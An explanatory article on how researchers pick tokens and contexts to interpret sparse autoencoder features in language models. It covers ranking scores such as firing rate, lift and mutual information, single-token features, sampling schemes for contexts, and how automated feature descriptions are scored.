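# Choosing tokens and contexts to interpret sparse autoencoder features, and why unrelated tokens appear together

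## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and what does it mean to interpret one?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into many parts called features. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model computes its output. Each feature is active on some stretches of text and inactive on the rest. To find out what a feature represents, researchers read the text on which it is most active. If that text is all genetic code, for example, they label the feature "DNA". Most features are harder to label. The tokens that researchers collect for a single feature can look unrelated, and it takes some work to tell whether this is because of the feature itself or how they collected the tokens.

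### Tokens, activation vectors and neurons

Before a language model processes a text, a program splits it into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, or sometimes single bytes. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studies a small model in which the Arabic letter ث takes up two tokens, neither of which means anything by itself. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an activation vector, and recomputes that vector at every layer. The news article classifier in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) has vectors of 768 numbers per token. As the model recomputes a token's vector, it mixes in information from other tokens in the passage, so the same word has a different vector in a different sentence. An SAE receives only the vector, not the token itself.

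In some layers, each number in such a vector is the output of one neuron. Many neurons don't stand for a single concept, so we can't interpret the vector just by listing what each neuron means. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while a neuron or feature with a single meaning is called monosemantic. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set a stricter condition for polysemanticity: two distinct concepts must each produce a large activation, and changing those activations must alter the model's behaviour on both.

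The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. Suppose that each concept j has its own direction φⱼ, of length one, and that an activation vector is a weighted sum of these directions, x ≈ Σ αⱼφⱼ. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, but for a great many that are nearly at right angles. Measuring x along one of them gives

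φᵢ·x ≈ αᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ αⱼ(φᵢ·φⱼ)

The first term is the strength of the concept, and the sum is interference from the other concepts. If only a few concepts are present at a token, most of the αⱼ are zero and the interference stays small. A single neuron, however, corresponds to one coordinate of x, so its value changes with every concept whose direction has a sizeable entry in that coordinate. Citations and Korean text can therefore activate the same neuron even though they are unrelated.

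Barez and colleagues point out that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common inputs, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model can predict A's successor perfectly, but it must assign equal probability to the other three successors whenever the neuron is off. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two successors, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though superposition is impossible with only one neuron.

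### The equations

An SAE searches for useful directions without any list of concepts to start from. It has one hidden layer, and two lines describe it:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here x is the activation vector, with d numbers, and a is the hidden layer, with n numbers, where n is usually several times d. Each hidden unit is one feature. Row i of the matrix W_enc is the feature's encoder direction. The SAE measures x along this direction, adds a bias, and applies a function σ such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, to get aᵢ, the feature's activation at that token. Column i of W_dec is the feature's decoder direction, which is multiplied by aᵢ and added to the reconstruction x̂. A feature's encoder and decoder directions can differ. In a replication published alongside the paper by Bricken and colleagues, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only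 0.5 between them (identical directions would score 1). He attributes this to the encoder having to detect a feature while avoiding interference from similar ones, whereas the decoder only has to represent it.

With more hidden units than dimensions there are many ways to rebuild x, most of them uninformative. The sparsity constraint narrows the choice, by favouring solutions in which few features are active at once. In the original version it is a second term in the training loss:

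L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ

The constant λ sets the trade-off between low reconstruction error and low activations. Penalizing the number of active features would be more direct, but that number has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't reduce it. Penalizing the sum of activations avoids this problem, but an SAE can lower the sum without becoming sparser by shrinking every aᵢ and lengthening the decoder columns to match. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by multiplying each aᵢ in the penalty by the length of its decoder column. Other work fixes that length at one.

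The penalty also shrinks the activations of features that are clearly present, and newer designs avoid this. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and sets any activation below it to zero. A top-k SAE keeps the k largest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero, so a feature can be zero on a token that fits it well because k other features had larger values there.

SAEs vary greatly in size. Kerrigan and colleagues expand 768 dimensions into 6,144 features, of which exactly 8 are active on any token. Bricken and colleagues focus on an SAE with 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 of those features were active per token.

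### Features come without names

The training loss has no term for meaning. After training, each feature is a row of one matrix and a column of another, and someone has to work out what it represents, if anything. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes the common procedure, which is to gather examples on which the feature is active and ask a language model for a label that covers them. The label is therefore a hypothesis about a sample of text. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, describes the same procedure in its documentation, *SAE Features*. A language model receives the feature's top activations and writes an explanation, and for some features a model also scores the explanation on a scale up to 100.

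The word "feature" can obscure this because papers use it in two ways. Barez and colleagues reserve it for a structure whose activation predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it, so a feature has a meaning by definition. Templeton and colleagues, like Kerrigan and colleagues, use it for any hidden unit of the SAE. It makes sense to ask whether a given feature has one meaning, several or none only in the second usage, which is the one meant below.

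A full interpretation states when a feature is active and how it affects the model's output, and Bricken and colleagues require the two to be consistent. The effect on output is separate evidence because the SAE is trained only on activation vectors, not on what the model later does with them. For example, if a feature is active on DNA and also makes the model predict more DNA, the second fact supports the interpretation in a way that training did not guarantee.

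### Reading a feature dashboard

Researchers usually first see a feature on its dashboard, a page that shows this evidence side by side. The DNA feature that Bricken and colleagues analyse is a convenient example.

The largest part of the page shows contexts, the passages around the tokens on which the feature is active, starting with those where it is most active. The shading on each token shows how strongly the feature activated there. For this feature, the passages contain long runs of the capital letters A, T, C and G, and the shading shows that the feature is often inactive for the first few tokens of a sequence and becomes active later in the run. The page also includes a sample of passages where the feature is less active.

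A histogram of activations shows how many tokens activate the feature at each strength, so the reader can see how much of the feature's activity the top passages represent. The strongest examples may all come from a thin tail of the distribution, while most active tokens have much weaker activations, where the meaning is often less distinct. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic to someone who reads only the top examples. Joseph Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, finds feature dashboards very useful but, for the same reason, potentially very misleading.

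A feature also has promoted tokens, which it makes more likely to come next. Bricken and colleagues find them by multiplying the feature's decoder direction by the model's remaining weights, which gives every token in the vocabulary a number called a logit weight. The DNA feature's highest logit weights are for combinations such as AGT and GCC. Logit weights capture nearly all of a feature's effect in their one-layer model, but they are a rougher guide in deeper models, where later layers can change the result.

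The tokens a feature promotes and the tokens that activate it are different lists that are easy to confuse. Bloom shows a "President" feature in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, that promotes the first names of presidents. A reader who mistook those names for the text that activates the feature would misunderstand what the feature does.

Public dashboards follow the same layout. One page on Neuronpedia covers a feature from Google's Gemma 2 model that concerns the word "dashboard". Its ten promoted tokens are all variants of "dashboard" or "dash", with weights from 2.17 down to 1.12. The page lists an activation density of 0.003%, which is the share of tokens on which the feature is active. The page draws on 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, so if the density refers to those prompts, the feature was active on fewer than a hundred tokens in total.

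### Three things that people call a cluster

"Cluster" can mean a feature's token list, the tokens that rank highest for that feature by a stated score such as activation or logit weight.

It can also mean a context cluster, a subset of one feature's contexts that resemble each other. In the smallest SAE that Bricken and colleagues trained, with 512 features, a single feature covers base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In their SAE with 4,096 features, three features cover base64: one is active mainly on letters, one mainly on digits, and one on base64 strings that encode readable text. All three patterns had been context clusters within the single feature.

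It can also mean a group of several features. The three base64 features form a feature group because their decoder directions are close together. Hussein and colleagues map 16,384 features from Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. They colour the map by hierarchical clustering and have a language model name each cluster. Each name describes many features, which each have their own tokens and contexts.

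### Contamination, and where an odd token comes from

Contamination is the presence of tokens in a list or feature group that don't share the meaning someone has assigned to it. The term is descriptive and has no standard measure. Which tokens count as contamination depends on the label. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet appears to be weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. Those landmarks are contamination if the feature is labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" but not if it is labeled "San Francisco landmarks".

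A second Neuronpedia page shows a token list that includes unrelated tokens. The page is for a GPT-2 Small feature with the automatic label "words related to dashboards". The list of promoted tokens begins with "boards", "board" and "dash", which fit the label, and "cam" fits as part of "dashcam". The list also includes "rane", "buck" and "ription", which do not fit.

If a clustering program placed Bricken and colleagues' Hebrew feature in a group labelled "Arabic script", Hebrew letters would appear among the group's tokens. This could happen even if the Hebrew and Arabic features were both perfectly monosemantic, because the error would be entirely in the grouping.

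An odd token can appear in a feature's token list for three reasons, and more than one may apply: the ranking method put it there, it and the other tokens share a context that the list omits, or the feature mixes concepts.

"Rane" and "buck" seem to appear because the page always prints ten promoted tokens, whether or not all ten are meaningful. Their weights are 0.74 and 0.71. The tokens that the same feature suppresses most, including "psons", "zzo" and "ervation", have weights between −0.75 and −0.62 and no visible theme, so weights of about 0.7 in either direction may be little more than interference. This evidence is only suggestive, because "Dash" with a capital letter also has a weight of 0.74 and plainly belongs. If this explanation is right, a different score or a shorter list would remove the unrelated tokens without changing the feature.

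Other tokens seem unrelated only because their context is missing. The DNA feature is active on an apostrophe and hyphen in the string 5'-TCT. That punctuation would look like an error in a bare list, but the passage shows that it is part of the notation that introduces a sequence. When Bricken and colleagues switched the feature off, the model got worse at predicting the letters that followed. Another of their features is most active on "the" in mathematical writing and also on "special" and "this", in each case before a mathematical noun phrase. The passage has to be long enough to show the connection, and users of the tool that Kerrigan and colleagues built complained that its snippets were sometimes too short. When those users pasted a snippet back in as a test, the activations could differ from the original ones, which tokens outside the snippet had influenced.

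The remaining features are active on several distinct concepts, and Kerrigan and colleagues count these as poor features. Bricken and colleagues do not believe their own features are completely monosemantic, and suspect that some mixing remains at low activations. If a feature behaved like their neuron that responds to both citations and Korean text, unrelated tokens would still appear together under any sensible ranking, and longer passages would only make the separate meanings easier to see.

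## How are the tokens that activate a feature ranked?

To make a token list, a researcher runs the language model over a corpus, passes each activation vector to the SAE, and records the token and the feature's activation at every position. A common token may have tens of thousands of entries, nearly all of them zero. Ranking the tokens means reducing each token's entries to a single number. There are several reasonable ways to do this, and they can put different tokens at the top. The choice matters a lot because existing analyses describe features almost exclusively by their top-activating tokens or their decoder weights, as Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) observe in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*.

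### Six scores

For a given feature and a token t, let N be the number of times t occurs in the corpus, n the number of those occurrences on which the feature is active, and S the sum of its activations on them. Let p be the feature's overall firing rate, which is the share of all positions in the corpus on which it is active. The usual scores are:

- maximum activation: the largest activation on any occurrence of t
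- mean activation when active: S / n
- count of activations: n
- summed activation: S, which equals the count times the mean
- firing rate: n / N
- lift: (n / N) / p

A token's maximum activation comes from one position out of perhaps thousands, so a single odd passage can put a token at the top. Tokens that activate the feature often also tend to rank higher, because 300 activations offer more chances of an extreme value than three. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a version of this rule for whole texts, selecting the K texts with the largest values for the feature. Its formula measures each text against the feature's decoder direction rather than its encoder direction, so the selected texts may not be those with the highest activations.

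A token's mean activation when the feature is active depends less on any one position, but it excludes occurrences where the feature is inactive. A token that activates the feature once in 50,000 occurrences can therefore have the same mean as one that activates it every time. The number of activations doesn't reflect their strength, and it favours common tokens, which can activate the feature many times even at a very low rate. Summed activation is the product of this count and the mean, and it measures how much of the feature's total activity falls on the token.

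Firing rate is the number of times a feature is active on a token divided by the number of times the token occurs, so a token doesn't rank higher just because it is common. It estimates the probability that the feature is active, given the token. Lift divides this probability by the feature's overall rate, which is the fraction of all positions where it is active. A lift of 1 means that the feature is as likely to be active on the token as on text in general. Because the overall rate is the same for all of a feature's tokens, firing rate and lift rank them in the same order. Lift is useful for comparing different features. A firing rate of 10% is a lift of only 1.25 for a feature that is active on 8% of all positions, but a lift of 1,000 for a feature that is active on 0.01% of them.

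Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, rank tokens by mean activation over all occurrences, including those where the activation is zero. This score, S / N, combines rate and strength, since it equals the firing rate times the mean activation when active. They want tokens that will activate the feature when inserted into unrelated text, so a token that activates it strongly but rarely would be a poor choice.

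*Breaking Bad Tokens* (Goyal, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) ranks features for a given text, the reverse of ranking tokens for a given feature. To make a model's output less toxic, the researchers looked for features that respond to a sequence of profane and derogatory words, so that they could suppress them. They selected the five features with the highest activations and, separately, the ten features active on the most tokens. After they discarded irrelevant features from both sets by hand, the set chosen by count reduced toxicity more. This is modest evidence for counting, because that set started with more candidates, and the features that are best for changing a model's output need not be the ones that a token list describes best.

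### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe a feature active on 0.1% of positions, so p = 0.001. The space before a word is part of the token, and "_qx" is the kind of fragment found in variable names.

| Token | Occurrences | Activations | Mean when active | Summed activation | Firing rate | Lift | Smoothed firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " the" | 50,000 | 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.004 | 4 | 0.004 |
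| " bank" | 400 | 300 | 4 | 1,200 | 0.75 | 750 | 0.714 |
| " river" | 250 | 180 | 3 | 540 | 0.72 | 720 | 0.667 |
| " Thames" | 5 | 5 | 8 | 40 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.201 |
| "_qx" | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.049 |

Ranking by count puts " the" second, ahead of " river", although the feature is inactive on 99.6% of its occurrences. Ranking by mean activation when active puts "_qx" first and " Thames" second, based on only six observations in total. Ranking by summed activation puts " bank", " river" and " the" in the top three. The first two are plausible, but " the" still ranks above " Thames" because its 200 weak activations add up to more than five strong ones.

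Firing rate and lift move " the" to the bottom, but "_qx" and " Thames" now tie for first place with perfect firing rates. The score that Ma and colleagues use has the same problem, ranking "_qx" first at 9 and " Thames" second at 8, followed by " bank" at 3, " river" at 2.16 and " the" at 0.002. The table doesn't show how the tokens would rank by maximum activation, because it gives only their mean activations. "_qx" would score 9, and " bank" would rank above it if even one of its 300 activations exceeded 9.

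Each of these orders can be useful. Summed activation shows where most of the feature's activity falls, which matters if a label is supposed to account for that activity. Firing rate shows which tokens reliably activate the feature. But someone who reads only the top two entries would see " bank" and " river" in one list and "_qx" and " Thames" in another, and might conclude from the second that the feature mixes unrelated things.

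### Minimum counts and smoothing

The perfect score of "_qx" means very little. Suppose 10,000 tokens each occur once in the corpus. A feature active on 0.1% of positions would be active on about ten of them by chance, and each of those ten would have a firing rate of 1. With a large vocabulary, chance matches like these can fill the top of an uncorrected list.

The simplest remedy is to ignore tokens that occur too rarely. A minimum of five occurrences removes "_qx" and keeps " Thames", which then leads the list by firing rate. A minimum of ten removes both. Ma and colleagues, who also rank sequences of two and three tokens, require at least three occurrences for a pair and two for a triple. Long sequences seldom repeat, so low minimums are hard to avoid, but with only two occurrences required, a triple can reach the top of the list by coincidence.

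A minimum count treats tokens just above and just below the cut-off very differently. Smoothing has a more gradual effect. It adds m imaginary occurrences of every token, on which the feature is active at its overall rate p:

smoothed firing rate = (n + mp) / (N + m)

With m = 20 and p = 0.001, this becomes (n + 0.02) / (N + 20), which is about 0.714 for " bank", 0.667 for " river", 0.201 for " Thames", 0.049 for "_qx" and 0.004 for " the". Most readers would probably have chosen this order, with the two well-attested words first, then the rare but fitting name, the accidental token and the article.

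The ranking depends on m, however. With m = 1, " Thames" comes first at 0.83, followed by " bank" at 0.75, " river" at 0.72 and "_qx" at 0.50. With m = 20, " Thames" would need to occur about 50 times, and activate the feature every time, to match " bank". The choice of m determines how many occurrences a token needs before its own activation rate outweighs the feature's average, so a published list should state the value used.

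Smoothing can also lower a token's rank when there is little doubt that the feature responds to it. If the five occurrences of " Thames" were independent, a feature with p = 0.001 would be active on all of them by chance with probability 0.001⁵, or one in 10¹⁵. The exact firing rate is still uncertain, since five out of five is also quite likely if the true rate is 0.8. However, the occurrences may well not be independent. If all five come from one article about London, they are closer to one observation than to five, and counting documents as well as occurrences would reveal this.

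### Mutual information

Common words also distort lists of promoted tokens, which depend on the model's output vector for each word. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* explains that frequent words often have longer output vectors. At the same angle to the feature's direction, a longer vector gives a larger logit weight, so a frequent word can rank highly even if its vector isn't closely aligned with that direction.

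In *Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call this frequency bias and argue that it makes existing methods emphasise linguistic patterns over semantic concepts. They instead choose the set of words with the greatest mutual information with the feature. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They use the model's output vectors rather than counts from a corpus, so their score doesn't replace the ones in the table.

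For corpus counts, the nearest equivalent is pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of lift. Lift also equals a token's share of the feature's active positions divided by its share of the corpus, which is why it corrects for frequency. Suppose the invented corpus contains a million tokens, so the feature is active at 1,000 positions. " the" makes up 20% of those positions and 5% of the corpus, so its lift is again 4. A common token therefore has a lift above 1 only if it is more common among the active positions than in the corpus as a whole.

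Taking the logarithm doesn't change the order, so pointwise mutual information still ranks "_qx" and " Thames" first. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a normalised version that Gerlof Bouma described in 2009, after linguists had the same problem finding pairs of words that belong together. It divides the score by −log P(t, active), where P(t, active) is the share of all positions where the token is t and the feature is active. The division penalises rare combinations. The normalised scores are 0.82 for " bank", 0.76 for " river", 0.57 for " Thames", 0.50 for "_qx" and 0.16 for " the". This is the same order as smoothing with m = 20 gives, but it doesn't require choosing a constant.

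Ordinary mutual information averages over all positions, including those where the token or the feature is absent. In the example, it ranks " the" third, with about four times the score of " Thames", because " the" accounts for far more of the feature's activations. Whether a method that uses mutual information corrects for frequency therefore depends on which version it computes.

### Which tokens to merge and which to leave out

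All of these scores depend on what counts as one token. A tokenizer usually has separate entries for " bank", "bank", " Bank" and "BANK", and each can take its own place in the list. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) prints several lists for features that respond to the word "Bayesian". One consists of "Ba", "ba", "Ba", "Ba" and "Ba". The repeated entries may differ by a leading space that doesn't show in print, or the list may rank positions rather than distinct tokens. Either way, the five entries give only one piece of information. Another list has "BAY", "bays", "Bays", "Bayesian" and "baie".

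*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) defines simple measures that can reveal this kind of repetition. Case consistency is the share of the top tokens that have the most common case pattern. For the list that starts with "BAY", it is 2 out of 5. Prefix diversity is the number of different three-letter beginnings divided by the number of tokens, which is 4 out of 5 for the same list. Converting the tokens to lower case first reduces it to 2 out of 5, so most of the apparent variety was capitalisation. The paper also measures the share of top tokens that begin with a space.

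Variants of a token should be merged before they are scored. If " Bank" occurred 20 times in the invented corpus, with 10 activations, the merged firing rate of " bank" and " Bank" would be 310/420, or 0.74. Averaging their separate rates of 0.75 and 0.5 would give 0.63, because the 20 occurrences of " Bank" would count as much as the 400 of " bank".

Merging can also hide a real difference. Ignoring case and spacing would combine the letter "A" in a DNA sequence with the article " a", so a feature that fires on the DNA letter but never on the article would appear to have a very low firing rate on both. Merging words by stem risks combining different meanings, since "park" and "parking" share a stem. It is safer to merge variants for display and keep the separate counts available.

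A list of single tokens can't show which word a fragment came from. Keeping only tokens that begin with a space, which usually start a word, produces cleaner lists. However, it would remove most of the list for a DNA feature, where tokens such as AGT occur in the middle of a long string. Ranking pairs and triples of tokens, as Ma and colleagues do, keeps the fragments and shows some of the surrounding text. It also helps with features that no single token activates. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that these make up 24% of the features in one SAE for GPT-2 Small, and attributes many of the others to the SAE's tendency to memorise common tokens.

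Finally, many pipelines add a special marker with no meaning to the start of every text. Models often produce unusually large activation vectors there, and a feature may respond to their size. If every text is 128 tokens long, including the marker, markers make up 0.78% of all positions. A feature that is active on every marker and otherwise on 0.1% of positions then has almost nine tenths of its activations on markers, which will lead the list by count, by summed activation and by firing rate. Researchers should exclude markers from both the list and the overall rate p. In this example, including them in p would make every other token's lift about nine times too low. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) goes further in part of its analysis and excludes any feature whose main token is a special marker or blank space.

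### When one word dominates the list

A feature's activations may fall almost entirely on one token or spread over hundreds. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) measures this spread with token entropy, −Σ q log q, where q is the share of a feature's active positions that hold a given token. If the feature in the invented example activated only on the five listed tokens, its entropy would equal that of about three equally common tokens. Entropy doesn't take activation strength into account, so " the" contributes about as much as " bank".

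Ma and colleagues calculate the share of a feature's activation that comes from the 30 tokens that activate it most. In Google's Gemma-3-4B-Instruct model, this share is lower in the middle layers than in the early or late ones. A fixed-length token list therefore covers less of a typical feature's activity in the middle layers, where researchers most often look for abstract concepts.

Cho and colleagues study the extreme case, which they call single-token features: those on which one word and its variants account for most of the activation. They detect them with two scores, calculated from the top 20 activating tokens. If v₁ and v₂ are the two highest activation values, then

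gap ratio = (v₁ − v₂) / v₁

Lexical purity is the share of the 20 places that the most frequent word occupies, counting variants in case, spacing and, in practice, inflection as the same word. A feature qualifies if its gap ratio is at least 0.3, its purity is at least 0.6, and its top token begins with a space, which is taken as the sign of a complete word.

In GPT-2 Small, 364 features qualify. One of them has the top token "triangle", followed by "triangles", "Triangle" and "triangular". Cho and colleagues report a prevalence of 1.48%, but they get this by dividing the 364 features, which come from all 12 layers, by the 24,576 features of a single layer. The 364 make up 0.12% of all 294,912 features. Most of them (331) are in the first layer, where they are 1.35% of the features, and the other 11 layers have only 33 in total.

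On average, 92% of a single-token feature's activation mass falls on its top token, compared with 34% for the features that Cho and colleagues call polysemantic. The 92% presumably includes variants of the word, since they also report that activation falls only to about 0.3 of its peak by the tenth place in the list. The difference between the two groups is expected because, as they acknowledge, the gap ratio selects for this kind of concentration. They also use "polysemantic" for every feature that doesn't meet the single-token criteria, which would include a feature with one clear meaning and many words for it, such as the DNA feature. A 34% share on the top token is therefore not evidence that a feature mixes concepts.

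The thresholds are looser than Cho and colleagues suggest. They call the thresholds conservative, citing a null model in which 20 tokens divide up the activation at random, following a Dirichlet distribution. The 99th percentile of the gap ratio under this null is 0.77, and they note that their threshold of 0.3 lies well below it. But a conservative threshold would lie above 0.77, so that random lists would exceed it less than 1% of the time.

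How often random lists exceed a gap ratio of 0.3 depends on the null. The simplest null treats every way of dividing the activation among the 20 tokens as equally likely. The probability that the gap ratio exceeds a value g is then the product of j / (j + s) for j from 2 to 20, where s = g / (1 − g). For g = 0.3, this is about 35%. The 99th percentile under this null is about 0.68, so the null that gave 0.77 must produce more uneven lists, and their gap ratios would probably exceed 0.3 even more often.

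The gap ratio alone therefore excludes few features. The detector is strict mostly because of the complete-word rule, which reduces the number of features from 4,227 to 364. The features it removes may well be dominated by a single token too, if that token is a fragment, a punctuation mark or a word at the start of a line. Which count is better depends on whether one is interested in words or in tokens.

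The number of qualifying features also depends on the length of the list. In a re-exported version of the data, it fell from 219 with five tokens to 164 with ten at the same thresholds, because weaker activations on other words lowered the purity. The main count of 364, with 20 tokens, comes from an earlier export, and Cho and colleagues caution that it isn't comparable with the others. With 20 tokens, purity should always be a multiple of 0.05, but the published examples include 0.64 for "Parks" and 0.87 for "Manhattan", so some values must come from a different number of tokens or a different calculation.

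A comparison with Neuronpedia's automatic explanations supports the selection better. These explanations contain the top token for 64% of the single-token features and 8% of the others. Stricter thresholds of 0.4 and 0.7 raise the first figure to 81% but leave only 148 features.

Cho and colleagues also tested whether models depend on single-token features. Wherever a feature was active, they subtracted its contribution from the activation vector, ran the rest of the model, and recorded the change in the logit of the feature's token (the model's score for that token before scores are converted into probabilities). They used other features of similar strength as controls. Across five models, with two kinds of SAE for two of them, there were 178 of 208 layers in which removing single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than removing controls.

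The size of the effect varies widely. The median change was −0.0024 for the Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and −0.37 for a comparable set of SAEs on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Even in the Llama model, the token usually stayed close to its original rank, which suggests that other features made up for the loss.

These experiments support the general claim that some features have a real connection to a single token. They don't validate the thresholds of 0.3 and 0.6, because they used a different method to select features. That method compared each decoder direction with the model's input vectors for tokens and kept only features whose gap ratio was above the 99th percentile for their layer.

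### A clean list and a mixed one

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, give an example where the same procedure produced one coherent list and one mixed list. They collected solutions that models had written during reinforcement learning, which gives each solution a numerical reward. They kept 1,000 solutions with high rewards and 1,000 with low ones, and trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the activations that these texts produced in Llama-3.1-8B. They used the rewards only to choose the texts, not in the SAE's training loss.

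They then looked at two features that distinguished well between the groups. To find each feature's top tokens, they ran the SAE over 50 examples and averaged the feature's strongest tokens. The top tokens for feature 15968 included "matrix", "rows", "theta", "(x" and digits, which they describe as a clean example of symbolic mathematics. Those for feature 4205 included "think", "values", "formula", "remember" and "must", along with some common function words (words with a mainly grammatical role, such as "the" and "of"). They interpret feature 4205 as procedural and evaluative language, but call this reading suggestive rather than definitive.

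The function words could come from the averaging. If the average includes only the strongest tokens from each example, then, like the mean when active, it leaves out the many occurrences of a function word on which the feature was weak or inactive. Function words also appear in almost every text, so they have 50 chances to be among the strongest. Alternatively, the feature may really respond to function words. The researchers trained the SAE for only 500 steps on batches of 16, so some features may well still be poorly separated. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the Gemma Scope SAEs with about the same number of features were trained on 4 billion tokens.

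The firing rates would help decide between these explanations. If feature 4205 is active on 0.5% of the occurrences of a function word, that word will rank far down the list under a score that includes the zeros. If the feature is active on half of them, the word will stay on the list under any reasonable score, and the label has to account for it.

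## Which contexts should be read, and how far does the choice change the result?

A feature that is active on 0.1% of positions has 10,000 activations in a corpus of ten million tokens. A person or a language model typically reads only ten to forty passages and writes a description that should cover all 10,000 activations. The method of picking those passages affects the description, much as the choice of score affects a token list. It also affects the numbers researchers publish to show that a description is good.

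### Four ways to pick the passages

All the usual methods start from the same recorded activations as a token list. A program cuts the corpus into windows of a fixed length and notes the feature's largest activation in each. The windows where this number is above zero are the feature's activating contexts. There are then four common ways to choose among them:

- Top-k sampling takes the k contexts with the highest activations.
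- Uniform random sampling gives every activating context the same chance.
- Stratified sampling sorts the contexts by activation, cuts the sorted list into equal parts, such as ten deciles, and takes the same number from each part.
- Activation-weighted sampling picks contexts at random, with a probability proportional to their activation.

Suppose a feature has 1,000 activating contexts: 10 with an activation of 10, 90 with an activation of 5, and 900 with an activation of 1. The table gives the average number of contexts at each activation level in a sample of ten.

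| Scheme | Strong (10) | Medium (5) | Weak (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation-weighted | 0.7 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Uniform random | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Stratified by decile | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 |

The last two rows are the same because every decile holds the same number of contexts. Stratifying by decile only makes the sample depend less on chance. A uniform sample of ten would contain only weak contexts about 35% of the time, while a decile sample always includes exactly one context from the top 100. "Stratified" can also mean dividing the range of activations into bands of equal width and sampling equally from each band. In this example, if the bands were two units wide, only three would contain any contexts, and a third of the sample would be strong contexts.

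*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing SAEs, combines two of these schemes. A language model writes each feature's description from the contexts with the highest activations and others picked by activation-weighted sampling, with the activating tokens marked. The benchmark then tests the description on 14 contexts: two of the strongest, two picked by activation-weighted sampling, and ten random ones from the rest of the corpus. It covers 1,000 features of each SAE and takes its 128-token contexts from a two-million-token sample of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text.

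### How researchers score a description

In automated interpretation, one language model, the explainer, writes a description of the feature. Another, the scorer, uses the description to predict where the feature is active in some text, without access to the activations. Researchers compute several different scores from its answers.

In simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature activates at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Simulation takes a lot of compute, and researchers have mostly run it on a small number of contexts where the feature is active. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, object that this doesn't test whether a description also fits text on which the feature is inactive, which is nearly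 all text. They propose several scores that test this and take less compute, including detection and fuzzing.

In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and decides which activate the feature, without having to find the token responsible. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passages are marked, and the scorer decides whether they fit the description. Only some of the marked tokens activate the feature. With equal numbers of right and wrong cases, guessing scores about 0.5 on both tests.

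Purity comes from an earlier framework called FADE, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the other three. The scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the described concept, from 0 to 2, and passages rated 1 are dropped as ambiguous. A program then sorts the remaining passages by the feature's activation, strongest first, and calculates their average precision. At each passage that expresses the concept, it calculates the share of passages up to that point, including that one, that express it. The score is the average of those shares. If only the first and third of three passages express the concept, the score is (1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83. A low score means that the feature is strongly active on text without the concept, so purity comes closest of the four to measuring contamination. Like contamination, purity depends on the label,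 so a description that is too narrow lowers the score of a coherent feature.

A description that names the right tokens can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B whose description is roughly "verbs that link a subject to additional information". The description scores 0.9 on fuzzing and only 0.43 on detection. The fuzzing test marks "is" in a phrase like "this is technically correct syntax", and the scorer only has to recognize it as a linking verb. In the detection test nothing is marked, and nearly every English passage contains a linking verb, so the description doesn't help to separate the passages. The feature evidently responds to only some of these verbs, and the description leaves out what distinguishes them.

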